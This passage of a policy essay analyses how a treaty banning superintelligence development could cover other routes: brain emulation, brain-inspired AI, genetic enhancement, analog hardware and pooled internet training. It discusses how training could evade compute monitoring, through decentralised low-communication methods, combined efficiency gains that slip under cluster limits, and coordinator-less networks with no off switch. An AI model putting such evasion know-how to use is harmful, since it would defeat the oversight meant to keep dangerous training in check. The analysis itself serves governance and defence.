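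This argument seems strongest for living neurons, which learn by themselves and need no algorithm that anyone understands. If somebody could grow and train a large, organised piece of brain tissue, that would be a biological route with little in common with chips. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence allows for this. Such tissue would be very far from a dish of neurons that plays Pong slightly better than chance, and it would face the same limits of speed and copying as other living brains.

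For the other kinds, the danger depends on how much computing a superintelligence needs. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough, a rival has no use for these chips. If it takes the computing of today's largest training runs, the chips are far too small and mostly can't train. They would matter most between these extremes, if a project needed several times more computing than 16 H100s provide and could get it from hardware that the rating missed. A blocker can narrow that range by rating new hardware cautiously.

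It would also have time to do so, because a new kind of memory cell usually takes many years to get from the laboratory to mass production. During that time its developers publish papers, raise money and book time at chip plants. A useful warning sign would be the first such machine to train a language model of a billion parameters from scratch at a cost close to that of GPUs. Until then, a ban would mainly hurt the makers of hearing aids, sensors and medical implants, who want these chips because their devices run on small batteries.

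## Computing pooled over the internet

Pooled computing mostly uses ordinary GPUs, so a mandate that controls AI chips already covers the hardware. The difficulty is that people can split a large training run between many places, linked by cable or over the internet, while inspectors would look for it in one of a few big buildings.

A company can link its own distant data centres, a consortium can pool clusters with different owners, and volunteers can contribute their home computers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed" only for training that one organisation coordinates, and "decentralised" only for training by a community with no central coordinator. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters to a blocker, who can send an order to a company more easily than to a community with no coordinator.

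### Why training needs fast connections

A developer trains a model on one batch of text after another. For each batch, the GPUs calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter so that the model does slightly better. In data parallelism, a common way to split the work, each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way, which means exchanging gradients about as big as the model after every batch.

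Data centres have special cables for this. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks trends in AI, works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3 and its 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one gradient, with 32 bits for each parameter, would take

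2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or just over eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so the training would last more than 5,000 years.

The machines must also stay synchronised, since none can start the next batch until all have finished the last one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. A company can replace the broken part and restart from a saved copy, but a network of home computers would be restarting most of the time, because owners may switch their machines off at any moment.

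### Training apart and merging the results

Researchers have greatly reduced the need to communicate. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for many batches.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point.
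4. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again.

Let θ be the shared model's parameters, θ_r those of site r after training alone, and R the number of sites. The new shared model is

θ − α × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_R)] ÷ R

where α sets the size of the step. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models.

Douillard and colleagues found that the sites could train alone for up to 500 batches with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut the exchanges from 235,000 to 470, and the total time they take from over 5,000 years to just under 11. Most projects therefore compress the changes as well. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each. The site recorded what it had left out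 and added it to later messages. This reduced the traffic more than 146-fold. If compression that strong also worked with 500 batches between exchanges, which nobody has shown for a model of DeepSeek's size, the exchanges would take about four weeks in total.

The savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train alone. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5. If efficiency kept falling at that rate, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Pooling therefore increases the number of chips a project needs. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls and other limits on computing power will remain useful.

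DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which is impossible for most home computers. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research instead divided the model's layers into seven stages. Each home machine holds one stage, processes the text and passes the result to a machine with the next stage. The company compresses these messages about a hundredfold. Slow connections matter less for bigger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the arithmetic. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), which takes a related approach to saving memory, reports training a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate GPUs over the internet.

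Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, is easier to spread across many machines. Each machine can generate attempts independently and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. But Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse on tests than the model it started from, and nobody knows whether pooling is the cause.

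### One company with many sites

Large companies already train models across several buildings, mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger training run, drawing 10 gigawatts. A company would build data centres beside 23 American gas plants with spare capacity and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of its own optical fibre. The sites would process each batch in about five seconds and exchange gradients in a quarter of a second, so they would not need DiLoCo. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed for the buildings. But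 Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure and requires permits in many places.

Such a project would be very hard to hide from inspectors. Even its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs, a size that Scher and colleagues consider easy to find. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for a leading model. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, cloud providers know who rents their machines, and laying the fibre is a large construction project. The main change for a treaty body would be needing inspectors at 23 sites instead of one. The MIRI draft addresses this by forbidding governments to spread their AI chips over more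 sites than the coalition can monitor.

### Strangers' clusters and home computers

Pooling computing power over the public internet started on a small scale. The first notable model was INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s belonging to approved partners. The table compares it with later runs. The last column is based on the usual assumption of six operations per parameter per token.

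| Run | Participants | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved clusters | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | Approved clusters | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Open to anyone, up to 20 clusters at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

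Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is the largest model of its kind by its makers' account. At least 70 participants joined at some point, each with eight or more NVIDIA B200 GPUs, so they were running small clusters rather than hobbyist machines. The clusters trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds merging their changes. Because anyone could join, the organisers used software to guard against cheating. It tested whether each contribution improved the model, penalised participants who seemed to have copied others, and rewarded the rest through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

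The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Llama 2 took nearly twice as much computation to train, so training over the internet didn't ruin the result, though better training data may explain part of the score. Jack Clark, an AI commentator and Anthropic co-founder, was more impressed by how Covenant AI trained the model than by the model itself. He writes in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) that people would have enjoyed the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

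Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of volunteers with gaming computers. Over 40 days, machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as a group of H100s in one place, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. In smaller experiments, the company found that training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others, but got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in a merge. At the same speed, the run's 330 machines would need more than four years to perform the 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft forbids.

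### Will pooled computing catch up?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the leading models, because developers haven't yet combined the many ways they have to save bandwidth. It is much less sure that anyone can gather enough chips. The largest internet training runs it found used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

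But the runs have grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year. After t years, a thousandfold gap would be

1,000 ÷ 4^t

which reaches 1 after five years, because 4^5 is 1,024. Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold.

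The trend is unlikely to last that long. Five years of growth at 20-fold a year would make the runs 3.2 million times larger, but Epoch AI estimates that pooled runs could grow by a factor of only 50 to 5,000. At 20-fold a year, they would reach that limit in one to three years, though Epoch AI itself says three to six. It bases the limit on two earlier networks. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

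In principle, there are plenty of chips to pool. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres held less than 2 per cent of them. But the companies that train leading models can afford efficient data centres, so they have little reason to join a slow network of strangers' computers.

The gap may also be wider than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, about 300 times fewer than a leading data centre. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply less than a tenth of that, which would make the gap more than 3,000-fold.

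The results from 2026 also suggest a slowdown. Covenant-72B is no larger than the top of the range that Epoch AI gave the previous December. If the 20-fold trend had held, a run about ten times that size should have finished by October, but none appears to have done so. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan for a larger run on the same part of the Bittensor network that had hosted Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, describes a demonstration in which four machines trained a 176-billion-parameter model. Both outlets cover the cryptocurrency business and tend to be enthusiastic about it, and neither report describes a finished model.

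The model that did appear on that part of the network in August was much smaller. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, competitors spent 70 days trying to improve a shared model with 10 billion parameters. Each competitor trained a challenger separately, and a challenger replaced the current best model only if it predicted text measurably better. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests.

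A blocking mandate would change the comparison by stopping the leading models from growing, so pooled runs would no longer have to keep up with that growth. Training Covenant-72B already took nearly half the computation at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, and a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could reach twenty times that threshold in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training an AI, so the real figure would be lower. The threshold also includes a safety margin, so unless algorithms improved a great deal, pooled computing could break the treaty's limits long before it could produce a superintelligence.

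Recruiting for an illegal network would also be harder. Folding@home peaked in 2020, when people wanted to help Covid-19 research. Far fewer would probably volunteer for a project that most governments had declared a threat to everyone's life.

### What counts as one cluster

The MIRI draft treats a group of chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition sets no maximum distance or minimum speed, so it covers linked company sites, pooled clusters and home computers. The 20 groups of GPUs training Covenant-72B at any one time would count as a single cluster of about 360 H100-equivalents, far above the limit of 16.

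A company with 23 sites could stay legal by declaring them all, and a consortium could do so by moving its machines into monitored buildings and letting the owners use them remotely. Volunteers could do neither without defeating the purpose of the project, since nobody will turn thousands of homes into inspected facilities. The draft therefore effectively bans large volunteer networks, though it never mentions them.

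This ban may be wider than Scher and colleagues intended. They chose the limit partly to spare hobbyists, and very few individuals own 16 H100s. But about 50 high-end gaming computers have the same capacity, and the definition applies whatever the machines are working on. Folding@home, which studied proteins, used some 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so on a plain reading it would have been an illegal cluster. The coalition could fix this by exempting networks that run only approved software. Folding@home's organisers could let inspectors check theirs.

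### Restricting the methods

The draft also restricts research on "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would let someone develop a superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues explain that dangerous training becomes much harder to prevent if it can use many chips scattered in small groups. Training methods that need little communication between chips would also weaken their proposal to connect permitted chips with cables that are fast enough for running existing models but, with 2025 algorithms, too slow for training new ones. Inspectors could still use cameras, measure power and rerun a sample of the declared work.

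A ban now could slow further improvement, but it could not withdraw the research and code that are already public. Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers on the subject for its review, and Pluralis Research has published its code.

It would also affect useful research. Hospitals that may not share patients' records can still train a model together if each trains on its own data and sends only the changes to the model, a method called federated learning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes the same approach as a way to train language models on ordinary people's devices. Kryś and colleagues think it could let developers use valuable private data without anyone handing it over, and they also see decentralised AI as a protection against a few companies holding too much power. The draft's exemption for medical applications would cover some of this work. The coalition could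 class the rest as Controlled research and ban only methods for training large general models across unmonitored sites.

### What an inspector could see

Large pools have so far been very easy to find, because they need strangers to join. Pluralis Research ran a public dashboard during its training run. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* announced an early version of the Covenant model to attract attention to the project, and the organisers later released the finished model and intermediate copies. Inspectors could download each copy and test what it could do. The Bittensor blockchain kept a permanent record of participants' accounts, which Lidin and colleagues used to count them.

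These projects also had coordinators who could receive a legal order. Machines could join the Pluralis run only through a gatekeeper program, and the company's servers saved copies of the model. Machines left the run about 15 times a day, so it would have shrunk quickly if the gatekeeper had stopped admitting new ones. The Covenant participants exchanged their changes to the model through storage rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company, which could have suspended the accounts.

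Pluralis-8B took only 40 days, so a treaty body that needed two or three years to act would be far too slow. But most of that time is for finding hidden projects, and anyone can find a network that advertises for members. A blocker could make agreements with internet and cloud companies in advance, so that they acted within days of an order.

Some developers want a network with no coordinator, in which the members' machines admit newcomers, check each other's work and carry on if any part fails. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have no off switch, though they knew of no training system that had become fully decentralised by 2025. Pluralis Research also wants to ensure that no member can extract the complete model. This would make the model harder to steal, but inspectors who seized a few machines would learn little about what it could do. A blocker should treat the first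 large training run without a coordinator as a warning sign, even if the model is harmless.

A consortium that didn't recruit in public, such as one a government organised, would have to supply its own chips. The draft's ordinary controls on making, selling and moving chips would then apply, as would its protections for whistleblowers.

### Watching home computers

The alternative to watching the networks is to watch every machine that might join one. Scher and colleagues object to this, and the practical details show why. The same graphics card runs games, edits family videos and helps to display private messages. To tell whether it was also training an AI, a government would need software on each computer to report what the card was doing, or internet providers to analyse every household's traffic. Either system could serve many other purposes, including tracking the government's critics.

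Such a system would also flag many innocent people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 of 100 million capable home computers belong to a forbidden network. A program that detects 99 per cent of the network's machines and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce 9,900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If the police visited every flagged household, more than nine in ten of those households would have done nothing wrong.

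A blocker has little reason to monitor inside people's homes while dangerous training needs thousands of home computers, because nobody can recruit thousands of volunteers without attracting attention. It can act against the organisers and leave the computers' owners alone. If better algorithms cut the number to a few dozen, public recruitment would no longer be a reliable sign of such training, and governments would find it much harder to resist calls for home monitoring.

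## How the routes together change the scope and feasibility of blocking

The table sets the five routes against the four questions that help a blocker decide whether to close a route or watch it.

| Route | Can it reach a superintelligence? | Lead time | What an observer would see | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, after a further stage that needs a lot of hardware | About a decade from a convincing mouse emulation; months if human scans already exist | Microscopes, storage, validated animal emulations | The chips that run the emulation |
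| Brain-inspired AI | Yes | Two years or less once the method works | Possibly nothing before a working program | AI chips, unless a few are enough |
| Genetic enhancement | Mainly by speeding up other routes | About 25 years | Clinics, donors, children | Eggs and sperm made from stem cells |
| Neuromorphic and analog hardware | Mainly by speeding up other routes | Years from laboratory to mass production | Papers, investors, orders at chip plants | Chip plants |
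| Pooled computing | Only with enough chips | Weeks to months | Public recruitment | Organisers and AI chips |

A blocker has to stop every route, so its chance of success can be no higher than its chance of stopping the one it controls worst. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each of four routes for as long as the mandate lasts, and a 70 per cent chance of blocking the fifth. If the outcomes are independent, it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. Perfect control of the four easier routes would raise that only to 70 per cent, while improving the hardest one from 70 to 80 per cent would raise it to 77. These figures are invented, but control over brain-inspired AI is clearly the weakest in the table, and stricter rules on embryos can't make up for that.

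In reality the outcomes are not independent. The routes draw on the same people, feed one another and partly share a chokepoint.

### Where the people and money would go

A halt to AI development would put many capable people out of work. If one in twenty of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies moved into brain emulation, that field of fewer than 500 people would grow by at least half. Scher and colleagues also count about 70,000 people at the top AI conferences, and the field would more than double if one in a hundred of them moved into it.

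After a halt, most AI engineers would probably move to start-ups that promise brain-inspired AI on cheap hardware, rather than to emulation. They already know how to design and train neural networks, and their investors want a product within a few years, which a map of a mouse brain doesn't provide. A halt would therefore send the most people and money to the route that a blocker is least able to control.

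Arms control has caused this kind of shift before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. The powers then competed in building heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Britain, the United States and Japan didn't agree to limit their cruiser fleets until 1930.

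Work can also move abroad. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous general AI, reports the sociologist James Hughes's objection that outlawing a technology only sends it to other countries. If nearly every country joins the agreement, this is a smaller problem for AI chips than for genetics, where national laws already differ.

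A blocker can compete to hire the researchers it puts out of work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues see it as a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs. Paying all 5,000 company researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of the price of the buildings for one 10-gigawatt training run. The money wouldn't win over people who think the halt is a mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that developers who see regulation as a nuisance may follow only the letter of it. Read literally, a chip-based mandate permits most of the work on the other routes.

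### How one route feeds another

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two technologies as coupled when developing one tends to bring about the other, either because the first is a necessary step towards the second or because the second is an obvious use of the first. A policy that looks good for one technology may look bad once the other is considered. His main example is emulation research spilling over into brain-inspired AI.

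People disagree about how strong that coupling is. Yudkowsky compares emulation to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers. It is much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747, so people who study the brain may build an AI long before they can copy a person. Sotala and Yampolskiy present this comparison alongside an opposite one, in which a builder who wants a sturdy house but knows no architecture may do better to copy an existing house. They think emulation research might produce an AI first, but wouldn't necessarily speed AI up very much. The bird is the better comparison if intelligence, like flight, rests on a few principles, but nobody knows whether it does.

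The routes are most dangerous in combination when progress on one removes a safeguard against another. A human emulation needs thousands of AI chips, which the MIRI draft keeps in monitored buildings. Efficient neuromorphic hardware that the rating formula missed would let someone run an emulation elsewhere, even if it didn't help anyone create one. Enhanced researchers would also undermine this monitoring if they found a learning method that ran on a few chips.

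Small advances can also combine. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 160 H100s, and clusters of up to 16 may operate without monitoring. A discovery about the brain cuts the computation to a quarter, so 40 H100s would be enough. A new analog chip is 2.5 times as fast as its official rating, so chips rated as equal to 16 H100s can do the work of 40. The project would still have needed a monitored facility after either advance alone, but with both it can use an unmonitored one.

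A blocker therefore needs someone to assess the routes together. The MIRI draft assigns chip tracking, chip use and research controls to separate divisions of its technical body. It also creates a division for technical reviews, which would be the natural place to combine the other divisions' findings.

Links between the routes can also help the blocker. Emulation, pooled computing and any form of brain-inspired AI that needs a lot of computing all depend on AI chips, so one group of inspectors can guard against all three. If chips became too cheap or too efficient to track, the inspectors would lose control of all three at about the same time.

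### Faster science from the AI that stays legal

The MIRI draft would halt progress in general AI, but it encourages specialised AI for purposes such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. Its technical body may let a medical project exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit under supervision. Some of these permitted systems would speed up the slow routes.

The clearest evidence comes from connectomics, where Google's PATHFINDER program has cut human proofreading about eightyfold. On the Wellcome Trust's estimates, proofreading used to make up at least 95 per cent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. With PATHFINDER, its share would be roughly a third to a half. Another improvement just as large would reduce the total cost by only about half, because the microscopes would still have to photograph the tissue.

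Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar pattern in the development of general AI: as machines take over parts of the work, the parts that still need people become the bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to brain science. If AI makes a share a of the work k times faster, a project that would have taken T years takes

T × (1 − a + a/k)

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is about 21 years after a ban that starts in 2027. If AI did half the work ten times faster, the wait would fall to about 12 years, and if it did 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, to about six. The second case seems unlikely while so much of the work is chemistry and recordings from living animals.

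AI may make genetic methods more powerful without making them much faster, because children would still take years to grow up. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts how changing a single letter of DNA would affect the activity of genes. Such tools could help researchers distinguish the variants that cause a trait from those that merely sit nearby, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the obstacles to editing embryos. But AlphaGenome's predictions are about what happens in cells and don't extend to how intelligent a person will be.

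The permitted AI may also keep improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training computation leaves developers free to make progress through better data and algorithms. The MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might find a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better.

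### Bans of 10, 25 and 60 years

The length of a ban largely determines how many routes it has to cover. Let D be its length, E the earliest plausible time from its start at which a route could produce a rival or seriously speed one up, L the lead time from the first visible sign, and R the time the blocker needs to find and stop a project. Then:

- if E is longer than D, the blocker can ignore the route;
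- if E falls within D and L is longer than R, it can watch the route;
- if E falls within D and L is no longer than R, it must close the route.

For a treaty body that starts work in 2027 and needs two or three years to act, the earlier estimates give these results.

| Route | 10-year ban | 25-year ban | 60-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Ignore | Watch | Watch, then close unlicensed human-scale work |
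| Brain-inspired AI | Close | Close | Close |
| Genetic enhancement | Ignore | Ignore | Watch |
| Neuromorphic and analog hardware | Watch | Watch | Watch |
| Pooled computing | Close | Close | Close |

Closing a route here means banning only part of it. For brain-inspired AI, the ban covers programs that learn with far less computation than ordinary networks, while theories of the brain stay legal but monitored. For pooled computing, it covers large general training runs outside monitored sites.

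A 10-year ban would look much like the MIRI draft with better rules for unusual hardware and efficient algorithms. When it ended, the optimistic date for a human emulation would still be a decade away, and a child selected as an embryo on the ban's first day would be about nine. A 25-year ban would run until 2052, so it would have to cover emulation. The first selected children would just be starting their careers by then. Repeated selection would take longer, because nobody can yet make human eggs and sperm from stem cells reliably enough to try it.

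A 60-year ban leaves time for two generations of enhanced researchers, the second designed with help from the first. It would probably also outlast most of the delays to emulation that Schons allows for. By then hospitals or laboratories may hold complete human scans, which would cut the warning time to months. Routes that nobody has listed are a larger problem. Sixty years ago, in 1966, no child had been born through IVF and nobody had mapped the complete wiring of any animal's nervous system.

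Some entries in the table depend more on assumptions than others. Emulation would arrive after a 10-year ban ended if AI shortened the wait to 12 years, but during the ban if AI shortened it to six. In the faster case, the gap between a mouse emulation and a human one would also shrink from a decade to under three years, and monitoring might fail. Genetic enhancement would change category only if someone learned to edit genes in adult brains.

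The entry for brain-inspired AI depends on Byrnes's guess that the new learning method is probably 5 to 25 years away. If every date in that range is equally likely, and developers need two more years to reach a superintelligence, the chance that one arrives during the ban is 15 per cent for a 10-year ban and 90 per cent for a 25-year ban. Even if there is only one chance in ten that such a method exists, those figures are 1.5 and 9 per cent, which are still too high to ignore when one rival could be fatal.

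Few agreements have a reliable end date. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke examined states the conditions under which it would end altogether. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, but its members would review it every three years. If acting on a review takes another two or three years, members need to look only about six years ahead each time, so an indefinite ban can start narrow and widen later.

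The exception is any step that nobody can undo. If members ignored emulation for ten years, as the table permits, they might find when they renewed the ban that someone had already published several complete scans of human brains. A rule against publishing such scans would burden almost no one now, since none exist, and it would preserve members' option to block emulation later.

### Three ways to write the mandate

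A fixed list of forbidden technologies is the easiest kind of mandate to obey and verify. Researchers know what is banned, and officials can't add a field without a new agreement. But new technology makes such lists outdated, as has begun to happen with American export rules written for digital chips. The writer Bill McKibben, arguing for limits on genetic engineering and AI, pointed out that Western countries had given up the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants called CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that both had reasonable alternatives, whereas general AI probably has none. This is a particular problem for lists, because a ban works best when people can switch to something harmless, and the nearest substitutes for a banned AI system are the other routes to superintelligence.

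The opposite design defines a superintelligence by what it can do and lets officials ban whatever might lead to one, so nobody could escape the rule by building with different materials. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two proposals of this kind. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend a line of research once experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

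Its weakness is that officials have a strong incentive to be too strict. An official who lets a dangerous project continue may be responsible for a catastrophe, while nobody can prove that a cancelled project would have been safe. Officials will therefore tend to ban doubtful projects, and the bans could keep expanding because almost any advance could be said to help a rival. The MIRI draft carries some of this risk because its members promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

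A third design is a narrow ban with a list of signs that would justify widening it. For example, a validated emulation of a mammal might trigger licensing for human scans, and a second laboratory generation of human embryos might trigger inspections of fertility clinics. This design fails if people notice a sign too late. Goertzel and a co-author suggested that governments might not regulate general AI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that general AI was possible. They feared that human-level AI could then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating.

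The amendment rule in the MIRI draft combines discretion with gradual widening of scope. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the training limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto the approval.

If a laboratory reported a program that learns with a hundredth of the usual computation, the Director-General could ban further work the same day. That speed is necessary because, by Byrnes's estimate, a group with 16 H100s could train a brain-like AI in 15 days, so it could do this twice before the emergency order expired. If either government then refused its approval, the research would become legal again, and everyone would know which discovery had alarmed the officials. The draft has no rule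 on whether the Director-General could reissue the order.

The emergency power would not help if covering a large culture of living neurons required a new definition of AI, because a change that basic needs a formal amendment. Amendments take effect when the Council's members agree. With two members, that could take a day or never happen. Other countries may recommend amendments but can't vote on them. Scher and colleagues want major changes to be difficult, partly so that overzealous officials can't burden the public for little benefit. Treaties can be extremely hard to amend, and nobody has ever amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

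The coalition could avoid deadlock by agreeing in advance on the signs and the responses. When a sign appeared, the new restriction would start automatically and continue until the Council voted to lift it. A veto would then keep the restriction in place, whereas under the present draft a veto ends it. But one government could keep another's industry closed by refusing to vote. Finke warns that companies would work to meet the wording of any condition regardless of its purpose, and that others might spend money to keep restrictions in place after the danger had passed. An automatic restriction that lasted one year, long enough for a scientific review, seems a reasonable compromise.

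Widening the mandate gradually suits emulation, enhancement and new hardware, because signs of them appear early. It works badly for brain-inspired AI and pooled computing, where banning a short list of activities from the first day would be safer.

### When coverage becomes the greater danger

To block every route, the holder of a mandate would need a say in what neuroscientists publish, which embryos parents choose and what people compute on their graphics cards at home. Whoever held these powers could use them against political opponents, and a government that already controlled the world's computing would be very hard to remove, so the mandate might be worse than the risk it was meant to reduce.

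Bostrom examines this dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If small groups could use such a technology, he argues, civilisation might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device that transmits sound and video to monitoring stations. He leaves open whether such a technology is possible, and he recognises that these powers could entrench a tyranny.

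A superintelligence that somebody could train on one gaming card would be a black ball of this kind. The other routes would not produce one, because they need chip plants, decades of work or thousands of volunteers. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little support to policing all the routes equally.

Whether extending the mandate is worthwhile depends on how much each extension changes the risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that complete coverage cuts the chance of a fatal rival from 5 to 3 per cent but adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a lasting world tyranny. Complete coverage is then worth having only if the tyranny would be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. It might not even reduce the risk of a fatal rival. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Mark Walker's argument that many people will sabotage surveillance that violates privacy too much. A coalition that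 antagonised doctors, parents and computer owners would also lose the informants it needed to find secret projects.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more authoritarian, since between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would limit abuse. Their argument is strong for inspecting AI chips, where the alternative is an unrestrained race, but much weaker for supervising fertility clinics, where the alternative is a mandate that inspects only chips.

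Time limits are a better protection. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when AI development could safely resume. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but developers may spend its last years preparing for a race, and lobbyists will concentrate on the renewal vote. A blocker could get most of the benefit by keeping the chip controls indefinitely and letting each extension into another field expire after three years unless members renewed it. Governments tend to renew emergency powers, so members should have to show what an extension had prevented before they could renew it.

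Exemptions can protect most ordinary research. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that most writers reject giving up whole fields of technology, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers "fine-grained relinquishment", which bans the dangerous parts and lets the rest continue. Countries renounced biological weapons without giving up vaccines, for example. Hughes doubts that AI research has a clear line between dangerous and safe work, and he is probably right about theories of learning. Several of the other routes do have such a line, because an inspector can tell a mouse brain from a human brain, and one laboratory generation of embryos from two.

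The remaining option is to leave some gaps open on purpose. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests, because inspectors would have had trouble detecting them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap such tests at 150 kilotons. The precedent is imperfect, because a missed superintelligence might end the world, unlike a missed nuclear test. But a blocker that insists on perfection everywhere still won't achieve it. In the example with the 70 per cent route, perfect control of the other four added only three percentage points to the chance of success. Policing reproduction and most of neuroscience would improve a blocker's chances by roughly the same amount.

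Home computers are harder to exempt from controls, because the most dangerous version of brain-inspired AI would run on them. If that version proved possible, inspectors of large facilities would miss it, and monitoring every household would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
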